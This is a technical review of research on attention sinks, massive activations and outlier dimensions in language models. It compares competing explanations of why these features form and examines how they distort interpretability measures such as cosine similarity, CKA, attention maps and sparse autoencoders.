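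Barbero and colleagues also changed one word in a prompt for Gemma-7B, such as "greatest" to "best", and tracked how far the effect spread. It spread much further without the beginning-of-sequence marker, as the theory predicts. But Gemma also predicts text worse without the marker, so the test compares a model working normally with an impaired one.

In another experiment, they trained models of the same size on 30 billion tokens to see whether the marker matters. When the marker always came first in training, the sink ratio was 90.84% on test text that began with it and 0.05% on text that didn't, and leaving it out raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56. When the marker had no fixed place in training, the ratio was about 65% whether or not the test text began with it. A model can therefore learn to rely on either the marker or the first position.

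### What marks out the first token

If a sink is useful, the network still needs a way to distinguish the token that should serve as one. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, tested three features of the first position: the marker, the position encoding and the fact that the first token can attend only to itself. Because the first token attends only to itself, its attention output contains only its own value vector, which they call value-non-mixing.

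They took 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens without a marker and forced the 16th token to attend only to itself in every layer. They then measured the share of heads with a sink on that token:

| Model | Sink on token 16, before | Sink on token 16, after | Sink on token 1, before | Sink on token 1, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% | 93.1% | 91.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% | 92.2% | 87.9% |
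| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% | 81.7% | 72.8% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% | 73.4% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% | 3.4% | 2.0% |

The 16th token also developed massive activations in all five models, though they were weaker in Mistral. Intervening only in early layers produced most of the effect.

By contrast, giving the first token's key the position encoding of a random later token hardly changed the sink in four models and strengthened it in Mistral. This edit changes only the key, so it doesn't completely rule out a role for position encoding.

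To separate non-mixing from self-attention, Kiya and colleagues used texts that repeat a single token. Every copy has the same value vector, so a token's attention output is that vector regardless of which copies it attends to. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position. When the researchers replaced the third token with a different token, the massive activations remained on the tokens before it and subsided on those after it. The pattern was consistent in three models, but in Mistral-7B-v0.3 and Pythia-1B it depended on the choice of tokens.

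These experiments explain how a trained model identifies its sink, but not why training produces one. They are compatible with both the no-op and over-mixing accounts.

*Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* (2026) extends the over-mixing account to massive activations. A sink reduces mixing among ordinary tokens, but every token could then absorb the sink's own content. According to the paper, massive activations prevent this by limiting the mixing between the sink and other tokens. This fits the earlier finding that massive activations make the sink's normalised vector nearly the same in every text.

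Its main evidence is that, with massive activations fully suppressed, removing the sink token's value vector restores the sink. The model therefore does not need the massive activations themselves, as long as the sink adds nothing to the attention output. In a trained model, the recovery must work through later layers, because a head computes its attention weights from queries and keys, not values.

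The paper also claims to explain how gates remove massive activations while largely preserving sinks. But in training runs by Sun, Canziani and colleagues, the most effective gates nearly removed both.

### Gradients that collect on the sink

All these accounts concern the forward pass, in which the model computes its predictions. Chen and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look instead at the backward pass, which works out how each part of the network should change to reduce the loss $\mathcal{L}$. If $g_t$ is the gradient at a head's output for token $t$, the gradient for the first token's value vector is

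$$\nabla_{v_1}\mathcal{L} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} A_{t,1}\, g_t$$

Each token contributes to this sum of gradients in proportion to the attention it gives. If all 63 later tokens in a 64-token text give the first token 90% of their attention, the first token's weights add up to 57.7, compared with an average of 1 across all tokens. The 57.7 includes 1 from the first token's attention to itself. Gradients that point in different directions partly cancel, so the actual imbalance depends on how closely they agree.

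Chen and Yao trained Llama-style models with 0.1 and 0.3 billion parameters and found the expected gradient spike at the first token, which they call a gradient sink. The spike appeared in both the key and value gradients and was several times larger in the value gradients.

A large activation weakens the gradient because RMSNorm ignores a vector's length, so a change of fixed size matters less when the vector is long. For a token's vector $x$ with normalised version $y$,

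$$\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert \le \frac{\max_i |\gamma_i|}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}\, \lVert \nabla_y \mathcal{L} \rVert$$

where $\gamma_i$ are the learned gains. For given gains and a given gradient at $y$, the gradient is thus at most a constant divided by the token's root-mean-square size. The first token in LLaMA2-7B has a root mean square of about 46, so this limit is about 230 times lower for it than for a token whose root mean square is 0.2. Chen and Yao's measurements closely follow the inverse relationship. They conclude that massive activations are the network's response to the gradient sink.

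The theory predicts that a model with another way to reduce this gradient needs smaller massive activations. Chen and Yao tested this by adding a function called V-scale, which shrinks short value vectors and leaves long ones almost unchanged:

$$\hat v = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\lVert v\rVert^2 + C}\, v$$

Sink tokens already have short value vectors. If $\lVert v\rVert^2 = C/9$, for example, V-scale reduces the vector to a tenth of its length and the gradient to a tenth in every direction except along $v$. The models trained with V-scale kept their sinks, which became slightly stronger in several layers. The first token's vector became clearly shorter at both model sizes, without an increase in loss.

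V-scale therefore reduced massive activations rather than removing them. Chen and Yao measure the length of the whole vector, so their results don't show whether any single value still meets the usual threshold of 1,000 times the median.

V-scale also changes the forward pass by moving the sink's value vector closer to zero. According to the mixing account, massive activations serve this function, so the same result would be expected under that account. The experiment therefore can't establish that gradients are the reason.

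McClendon and colleagues tested the bound more directly in their 51-million-parameter model. They removed one large channel at a time at the sink token and multiplied the resulting gradient by the token's root mean square. The product stayed between 0.89 and 0.95, so the damping depends on the token's overall size rather than any particular channel. Removing the largest channel changed the root mean square by only about 5%.

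They also point out that the bound gives only the minimum size the token needs to keep the gradient below a chosen level. It doesn't limit how much larger the token can grow, so it can't explain why massive activations peak during training, which depends on weight decay.

The gradient account also doesn't explain how training arrives at this response. In three-layer models trained on Guo and colleagues' toy task, replacing Adam with plain gradient descent left the sinks in place but removed the large vectors at the sink token. Gradients should still have collected there, so a gradient sink does not seem to be enough by itself to produce the large vectors. McClendon and colleagues' measurements in Pythia-410m suggest that Adam's rescaling matters because the raw gradients for the weights behind the large channels are far too weak to make those weights grow against weight decay, while the rescaled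 gradients are strong enough.

When Sun, Canziani and colleagues left early positions out of the training loss, sinks became rarer but the largest activation grew up to 11-fold. This is also hard to reconcile with the gradient account, under which weaker sinks should reduce gradient pressure and make activations smaller. The account could still hold if thousands of later tokens each gave the first token a modest share of their attention. The gradient depends on the total attention the first token receives, while the sink ratio only counts heads above a threshold.

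### Compression as a consequence

Researchers had also noticed that the hidden states in a model's middle layers seem to carry much less variety than those at either end. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that massive activations produce this effect. They stack the token vectors as rows of a matrix $X$. Its largest singular value, $\sigma_1$, measures how much of the matrix lies along a single direction. Let $M$ be the squared length of the first token's vector, $R$ the sum of the other squared lengths, and $\theta_i$ the angle between token $i$ and the first token. Then

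$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R, \qquad \alpha = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{i\ne 1}\lVert x_i\rVert^2\cos^2\theta_i$$

The proof is that $\sigma_1^2$ is the largest sum of the rows' squared projections onto any single direction, so it is at least as large as the sum for the first token's direction.

In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's two largest values average 2,557 and −1,507, so $M$ is about 8.8 million. If the other 63 tokens in a text have typical values of 0.2, $R$ is about 10,300. One direction then accounts for at least 99.88% of the matrix's total squared size, even if the other tokens have nothing in common with the first.

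The theorem assumes a massive activation and derives the compression from it. It does not show that compression helps the model, or that training produces massive activations in order to achieve compression. The compression also depends partly on how it is measured. Without the first token's row, the remaining tokens could be as varied as in any other layer, and later blocks normalise each token separately before processing it.

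The proof does not cover the link between massive activations and sinks, which was found by experiment. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues removed the first feed-forward block's contribution to the marker in LLaMA3-8B, the compression disappeared and the share of heads with a sink fell from at least 85% to zero. Li's edits also removed the sink in this model, but not in GPT-2 or Pythia-410m. Across six models, layer-by-layer changes in the marker's size correlate at −0.9 with changes in the compression measure, but at only 0.58 with changes in the sink.

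Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also propose that models mix tokens in the early layers, compress them and stop mixing in the middle layers, and refine predictions in the final layers. This describes where in the network the phenomena occur. To explain why they occur, the theory would also need to explain what causes the massive activation.

### Where the theories compete

The no-op and over-mixing accounts make mostly the same predictions, because a head that outputs nothing also mixes nothing. They differ on whether depth matters. Both Guo et al. and Ran-Milo found strong sinks in single-layer models, where repeated mixing is impossible. Sinks can therefore form without over-mixing, though over-mixing could still make them more common in deep networks.

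In Gu and colleagues' experiments with an extra key, heads avoided the key when its fixed value vector was long. This also favours the no-op account over the over-mixing account. A fixed vector contains nothing from other tokens, so attending to it limits the spread of information equally well whatever its length. A supporter of the over-mixing account could reply that adding the same long vector to every token also makes the tokens more alike.

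A better test would train models with the same number of parameters but different depths, on a task where the experimenter controls how often each head is useful. If sinks became more common with depth even when heads were useful equally often, over-mixing would have a separate effect. If sinks depended only on how often heads were useful, the no-op account would be enough to explain them.

It is still unclear whether the forward or the backward pass creates the need for massive activations. One experiment could leave the forward pass unchanged and weaken only the gradients that reach the sink token through its keys and values. If massive activations still formed at full size, the backward-pass explanation would be wrong or incomplete. A second run could shrink the sink's value vector in the forward pass but keep its gradient at full strength. If massive activations became smaller only in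 this run, their main function would be to keep the sink's content out of other tokens.

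## What recurrence means for reading a model's internals

Researchers who study a model's internals have to deal with massive activations, outlier dimensions and attention sinks, whatever causes them. These features can make unrelated words, or even unrelated models, look alike, and they make attention maps misleading. The evidence only partly supports the idea that they are fundamental to how language models work, although people may be tempted to conclude this because they appear in so many models.

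### Similarity scores that depend on one channel

Researchers often compare two tokens by the cosine similarity of their vectors $u$ and $v$, which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if they are unrelated:

$$\cos(u,v) = \sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

Suppose that two vectors have 768 channels. In 767 of them the values are unrelated random numbers with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, but the last channel is 50 in both. That channel adds 2,500 to the product, and each vector's squared length is about 2,500 + 767, so

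$$\cos(u,v) \approx \frac{2500}{3267} \approx 0.77$$

Without that channel, the similarity is usually within 0.04 of zero.

Because the cosine is a sum over channels, Timkey and van Schijndel could calculate each channel's contribution. They used 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia and four models with 768 channels each. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, two older methods that give every word a single fixed vector. The last column shows how much of the variation in similarity between pairs the remaining channels can explain after the top three are removed.

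| Model | Layer | Average cosine | Share from top channel | Share from top three | Variation explained without top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 97.2% | 23.2% |
| BERT | 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 88.9% | 4.8% |
| RoBERTa | 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 94.5% | 30.1% |
| XLNet | 11 | 0.981 | 99.6% | 99.7% | 15.0% |
| Word2Vec | – | 0.130 | 3.1% | 7.7% | 99.3% |
| GloVe | – | 0.104 | 10.5% | 29.6% | 95.4% |

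The last column shows that these channels also largely determine which pairs look more similar than others. This is a worse problem than a high average similarity, which would do little harm by itself. If the dominant channel had the same value at every token, it would raise all similarities equally without changing their order.

Standardising corrects for both effects by subtracting each channel's average over many tokens and dividing by its standard deviation, so that all channels count about equally. Subtracting the average alone removes the constant 50 in the example, but it would not help with a channel that is 50 at half the tokens and −50 at the rest. Timkey and van Schijndel found this limitation in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant channels vary widely.

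They then compared the models' similarity scores for word pairs with human ratings from four datasets. Standardising improved the match in nearly every layer, except the early layers of BERT. After standardising, the last layers matched human ratings about as well as the middle layers, which overturned an earlier conclusion that the last layers lose information about word meaning.

Standardising is less suitable for massive activations. If a channel is 2,557 at the first of 64 tokens and near zero at the others, its standard deviation is about 317. After standardising, the first token is 7.9 and every other token is about −0.13, so any differences between ordinary tokens in that channel almost vanish. Leaving out the first token is better.

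### How different models come to look alike

Cosine similarity cannot compare two models directly because their channels do not correspond. Researchers often use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) instead, which measures whether two models arrange the same tokens in a similar way. If $X$ and $Y$ contain the two models' vectors for the same tokens, with each channel's average subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert_F}$$

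where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F^2$ is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. The score ranges from 0 to 1, and rotating or reordering either model's channels does not change it. Two models can therefore get a high score because they share a sink token, even if their massive activations are in different channels.

Suppose that two models with 4,096 channels process the same 10,000 texts of 64 tokens. Both have massive activations of 2,557 and −1,507 at the first token, and all their other values are unrelated random numbers with a magnitude of about 0.2. Their CKA similarity is above 0.999, but it falls below 0.01 when the first tokens are excluded. Applying RMSNorm to all the tokens before computing CKA lowers the score only to about 0.5, because the first tokens' vectors still all point in one direction, even though they now have the same length as the others.

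*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) computes CKA between sites inside a model using every valid non-padding position, which would ordinarily include the first token. Most of its sites come after normalisation, so the distortion is probably closer to the milder case, but it could still make layers look more alike than they are.

Massive activations also affect estimates of how many directions a model uses. In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), one or two directions account for 50% to 90% of the variance in the middle layers of GPT-2 and Qwen2.5-1.5B. Llama-3-8B needs hundreds of directions, and its largest activation is only 30 to 40. Other teams found massive activations in that model, so the difference may come from which tokens were measured. Unlike GPT-2 and Qwen, Llama normally puts a marker before the text, so an ordinary word does not come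 first.

### Attention weight is not influence

An attention map shows how much weight a head gives each token, but not how much each token adds to the output. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of each token's actual contribution:

$$y_i = \sum_j A_{i,j}\,f(x_j), \qquad \text{contribution of token } j = \lVert A_{i,j}\,f(x_j)\rVert$$

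Here $f(x_j)$ is the token's value vector multiplied by the head's output matrix. A sink with a weight of 0.90 and a vector of length 0.05 contributes 0.045. A token with a weight of 0.05 and a vector of length 1 contributes slightly more, 0.05.

They applied this measure to BERT-base, using the Wikipedia passages from the study that first described heavy attention to the separator. The separators' contributions were small despite their large attention weights. Across heads and positions, the weight on a separator and the length of its vector had a rank correlation of −0.69, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. This supports the view that attending to the separator is a way for a head to do nothing. The sink is still needed, because removing it would shift its weight to other tokens.

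*How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) switches off a head by letting the current token attend only to itself and the first token, which serves as the sink. These two tokens already receive between 63.9% and 79.5% of the last token's attention in the models tested, so the edit is fairly mild. It works best when every text starts with the same marker, because an ordinary first word can carry information, as Ruscio and colleagues found in some heads of Qwen2.5-3B.

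Attention to the first token is also an unreliable sign that a head is idle. In *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 12 ways of identifying idle heads in 14 Llama, OLMo-2 and Qwen models. For each input, they zeroed the selected heads and checked whether accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, stayed within 1% of the original.

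| Model | Heads removable, chosen by attention to first token | Heads removable, chosen by best other score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.56% | 17.11% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.42% | 8.34% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.25% | 7.54% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 11.04% | 9.88% |
| Average of all 14 | 4.61% | 12.18% |

The average length of a head's output, relative to other heads in the same layer, was the best score for eight of the 14 models. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the last column uses the best of 11 scores for each model, chosen after seeing the results. But this selection is unlikely to explain the whole advantage, since the same score came first in most models.

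The same study adds evidence on OLMo-2-7B, the only model without massive activations in the survey by Owen and colleagues. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues selected the 15% of heads in its instruction-tuned version that attend most to the first token, which required a threshold of 0.077 on MMLU and 0.265 on PIQA, another multiple-choice test. Fewer than 15% of heads would therefore pass the usual threshold of 0.3 on either test, compared with 92% in LLaMA2-7B on short texts. OLMo-2-7B has some heads with sinks, but apparently far fewer than LLaMA2-7B.

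### Autoencoders and probes

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a model's vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to a recognisable concept. Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction, so very long vectors dominate that error. In LLaMA2-7B, the first token's vector has a squared length of about 8.8 million. An ordinary token's vector would have a squared length of about 164 if each of its 4,096 values were 0.2. A 1% error in the first token's length would then add about 880 to the squared error, over five times as much as ignoring the ordinary token completely.

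*Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, avoids this by excluding start markers, end markers and padding from training. It also divides all vectors at a given site by one fixed number, so that their mean squared length is 1. In LLaMA2-7B, if one in 64 of the included tokens were a first token, those first tokens would almost entirely determine that number, and ordinary tokens would have a mean squared length of about 0.001 after scaling.

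Excluding the start marker suits Gemma 2, which has massive activations only when the text begins with that marker. In LLaMA2-7B, the first full stop can have them too, so excluding the marker would not be enough. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) rescales GPT-2 Small's vectors to a length of $\sqrt{768}$, about 28. If each vector is rescaled separately, no token can dominate through its vector's length, but the direction of the sink token's vector still comes from a few channels.

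Leaving the sink token out of training also has a drawback, because the autoencoder never learns to reconstruct it. Replacing the first token's vector with the autoencoder's output could then remove the massive activation and ruin the model's predictions.

Another common method takes a vector from an earlier layer and applies the unembedding, the matrix that turns the final vector into a score for every vocabulary item. This gives little information about sinks. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) found that in LLaMA2-13B, the marker's large vector lies almost entirely in directions that have little effect on these scores.

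Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train on a model's hidden vectors to test what information the vectors contain. Many probes penalise large weights, which favours outlier dimensions because a small weight on a very large value can change the result. Standardising the dimensions first removes this advantage. A successful probe still shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it.

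### Nuisance or useful work

Timkey and van Schijndel also tested whether the channels that dominate cosine similarity matter for predictions. They zeroed one channel at a time in the last four layers and measured how much the predicted probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, zeroing the dominant channels had almost no effect. The mismatch between a channel's influence on cosine similarity and its effect on predictions was smaller in BERT. They concluded that these channels hide what the model has learned, but the test provides little evidence about the channels' role in earlier layers.

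Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023), in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, argue that some outlier dimensions do useful work. They fine-tuned eight models on five two-way GLUE tasks, with four random seeds each. In each fine-tuned model they took the channel with the highest variance and predicted the label from whether its value was above or below a threshold chosen on training data. The table gives average scores over the five tasks:

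| Model | Full model | One channel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 81.90 | 79.66 |
| ALBERT | 85.38 | 80.13 |
| Pythia-160M | 80.06 | 74.71 |
| Pythia-410M | 84.69 | 75.02 |
| Pythia-70M | 76.23 | 65.84 |
| BERT | 83.58 | 69.43 |
| DistilBERT | 80.48 | 63.94 |
| RoBERTa | 88.17 | 71.21 |

Rudman and colleagues conclude that a single channel encodes task knowledge in the first four models but not in the others. The GPT-2 results support this well. Pythia-410M is less convincing because one channel matches the full model on one task (91.41) but scores below chance on another (47.66). On average, one channel comes only slightly closer to the full model's score in Pythia-410M than in Pythia-70M, which they count as a failure.

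The experiment measures the channels after fine-tuning, so it doesn't show that they held this knowledge beforehand. Fine-tuning trains the network to separate the two labels, and this may be easy to do in a channel that already varies a lot. Other channels can also separate the labels. On one task, using only BERT's largest outlier dimension loses 22.7% of the full model's score, while using only its fifth largest loses 0.56%.

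In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) provide evidence that doesn't depend on fine-tuning. They studied the last layer of eight models on 50,000 Wikipedia passages and counted a channel as an outlier dimension if its median size was in the top 1% of all values in the layer. Then they set either these channels or all the others to zero and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly.

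| Model | Outlier dimensions | Accuracy, full model | Accuracy without them | Accuracy with only them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-12B | 36 | 43.0% | 34.3% | 4.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 28 | 46.6% | 41.9% | 1.7% |
| Llama3-8B | 12 | 49.2% | 41.8% | 1.2% |
| OLMo2-13B | 24 | 52.1% | 41.0% | 7.4% |
| Qwen-14B | 38 | 49.9% | 32.2% | 1.3% |
| OPT-13B | 4 | 42.7% | 42.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemma-9B | 6 | 48.4% | 48.0% | 0.1% |
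| Stable-12B | 23 | 49.4% | 30.2% | 0.0% |

Removing random channels instead of the same number of outlier dimensions never changed accuracy by more than 0.1%. In the first five models, the outlier dimensions favour frequent tokens such as "the" and "in". Without these dimensions, Pythia-12B predicts 11,116 different tokens instead of 7,504.

The outlier dimensions resemble a constant bias toward very common words. In Pythia-12B, they add about 5 to the score of "the", even in contexts where the model correctly predicts "States". The other 5,084 channels have to raise the score of "States" enough to overcome that addition. Raising the scores of very common words by default is sensible because a few of them make up much of any text.

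The result from Macocco and colleagues seems to contradict that of Puccetti and colleagues, who linked BERT's outliers to frequent input tokens and found that removing the outliers made BERT predict frequent words more often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because the studies used different architectures and defined outliers differently. The outlier channels they studied are also mostly specific to the last layer, so the two studies may describe different phenomena under the same name.

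The two sides of the dispute are largely compatible. A researcher can learn little about the difference between two words from a channel that adds nearly the same amount everywhere, but the model can still depend on that channel. Researchers have to test whether a particular outlier dimension is useful in each model and layer, since even Macocco and colleagues found that outlier dimensions favored frequent words in only five of eight models.

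### From "in every model" to "fundamental"

Calling a recurring feature fundamental could mean that every good language model must have it, or only that the usual way of building models produces it. Surveys of released models cannot show which is true because the models share so much of their design, and some share weights. For example, Meta made Llama-3.2 by pruning Llama-3.1-8B and training the smaller model to imitate a larger one. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues point out that similar attention behaviour in Llama-3.2 and Llama-3.1-8B is therefore expected.

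The role of absorbing spare attention recurs across separately trained models, but the particular channel involved does not. This role is very simple, so its recurrence is weak evidence that models also share more complex structure, such as the same concepts or reasoning steps.

A model can learn to favour frequent words before it uses outlier dimensions to do so. At step 500 of training, Pythia-12B already over-predicted words like "the" and "of", but it had only one outlier dimension in its last layer, and removing that dimension made no difference to accuracy. Outlier dimensions became numerous only around steps 3,000 to 4,000. Favouring frequent words is probably close to universal because all natural text has a skewed word distribution, but using a few outlier dimensions is only one of several ways to do it. Macocco and colleagues describe using them as a common strategy that is "by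 no means necessary".

Barbero and colleagues make a stronger claim about attention sinks, writing that their formation during training "seems inevitable". But all the models in their experiments used softmax attention. Unnormalised sigmoid attention or a suitable gate nearly removes sinks, so the claim holds at most for softmax attention without such a gate.

Even a model that already has attention sinks can lose most of them. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) trained GPT-2 further to use sparse attention. Afterward, attention to the opening marker remained mainly in the first three layers and was approximately zero from layer 5 onward.

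Other alternatives are less effective. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) reports that a learned sink like the one in GPT-OSS absorbed much of the spare attention in some heads, while in others the first token remained the main sink. The developers left it out of their final design. In the small models that Gu and colleagues trained, a learned key almost completely replaced the first token as the sink. The results may differ because GPT-OSS learns a fixed score for each head, whereas a learned key's score changes with the query. Sinks are thus avoidable, but some heads may not use the alternative a design provides.

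### Checks for a claim of universality

A study that claims different models share internal structure should rule out the possibility that they only share outliers. Four checks would catch most such errors:

- **Several pretraining seeds.** Different fine-tuning seeds are not enough, because all the runs start from the same weights. Rudman and colleagues found the same outlier dimensions across fine-tuning seeds, which shows that fine-tuning preserves them but not that a new pretraining run would recreate them. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) compares every pair of seeds within each training condition and cautions that a high CKA does not identify which features the models share.
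- **The first token excluded.** Delimiters with massive activations should go too. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compares 14 models only at the last input token. It also checks how often two models agree on which five inputs are closest to a given one, a measure that a single extreme input cannot dominate.
- **Medians reported alongside means and maxima.** In a 64-token text, one first token of length 2,968 and 63 others of length 12.8 have an average length of 59, which describes none of them.
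- **Results with and without outlier channels.** *How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) removes the five channels with the highest variance before computing CKA. Five may be too few in some layers, given that Macocco and colleagues counted 38 outlier dimensions in the last layer of Qwen-14B. If the similarity disappears as more of these channels are removed, the models share little beyond their outliers.
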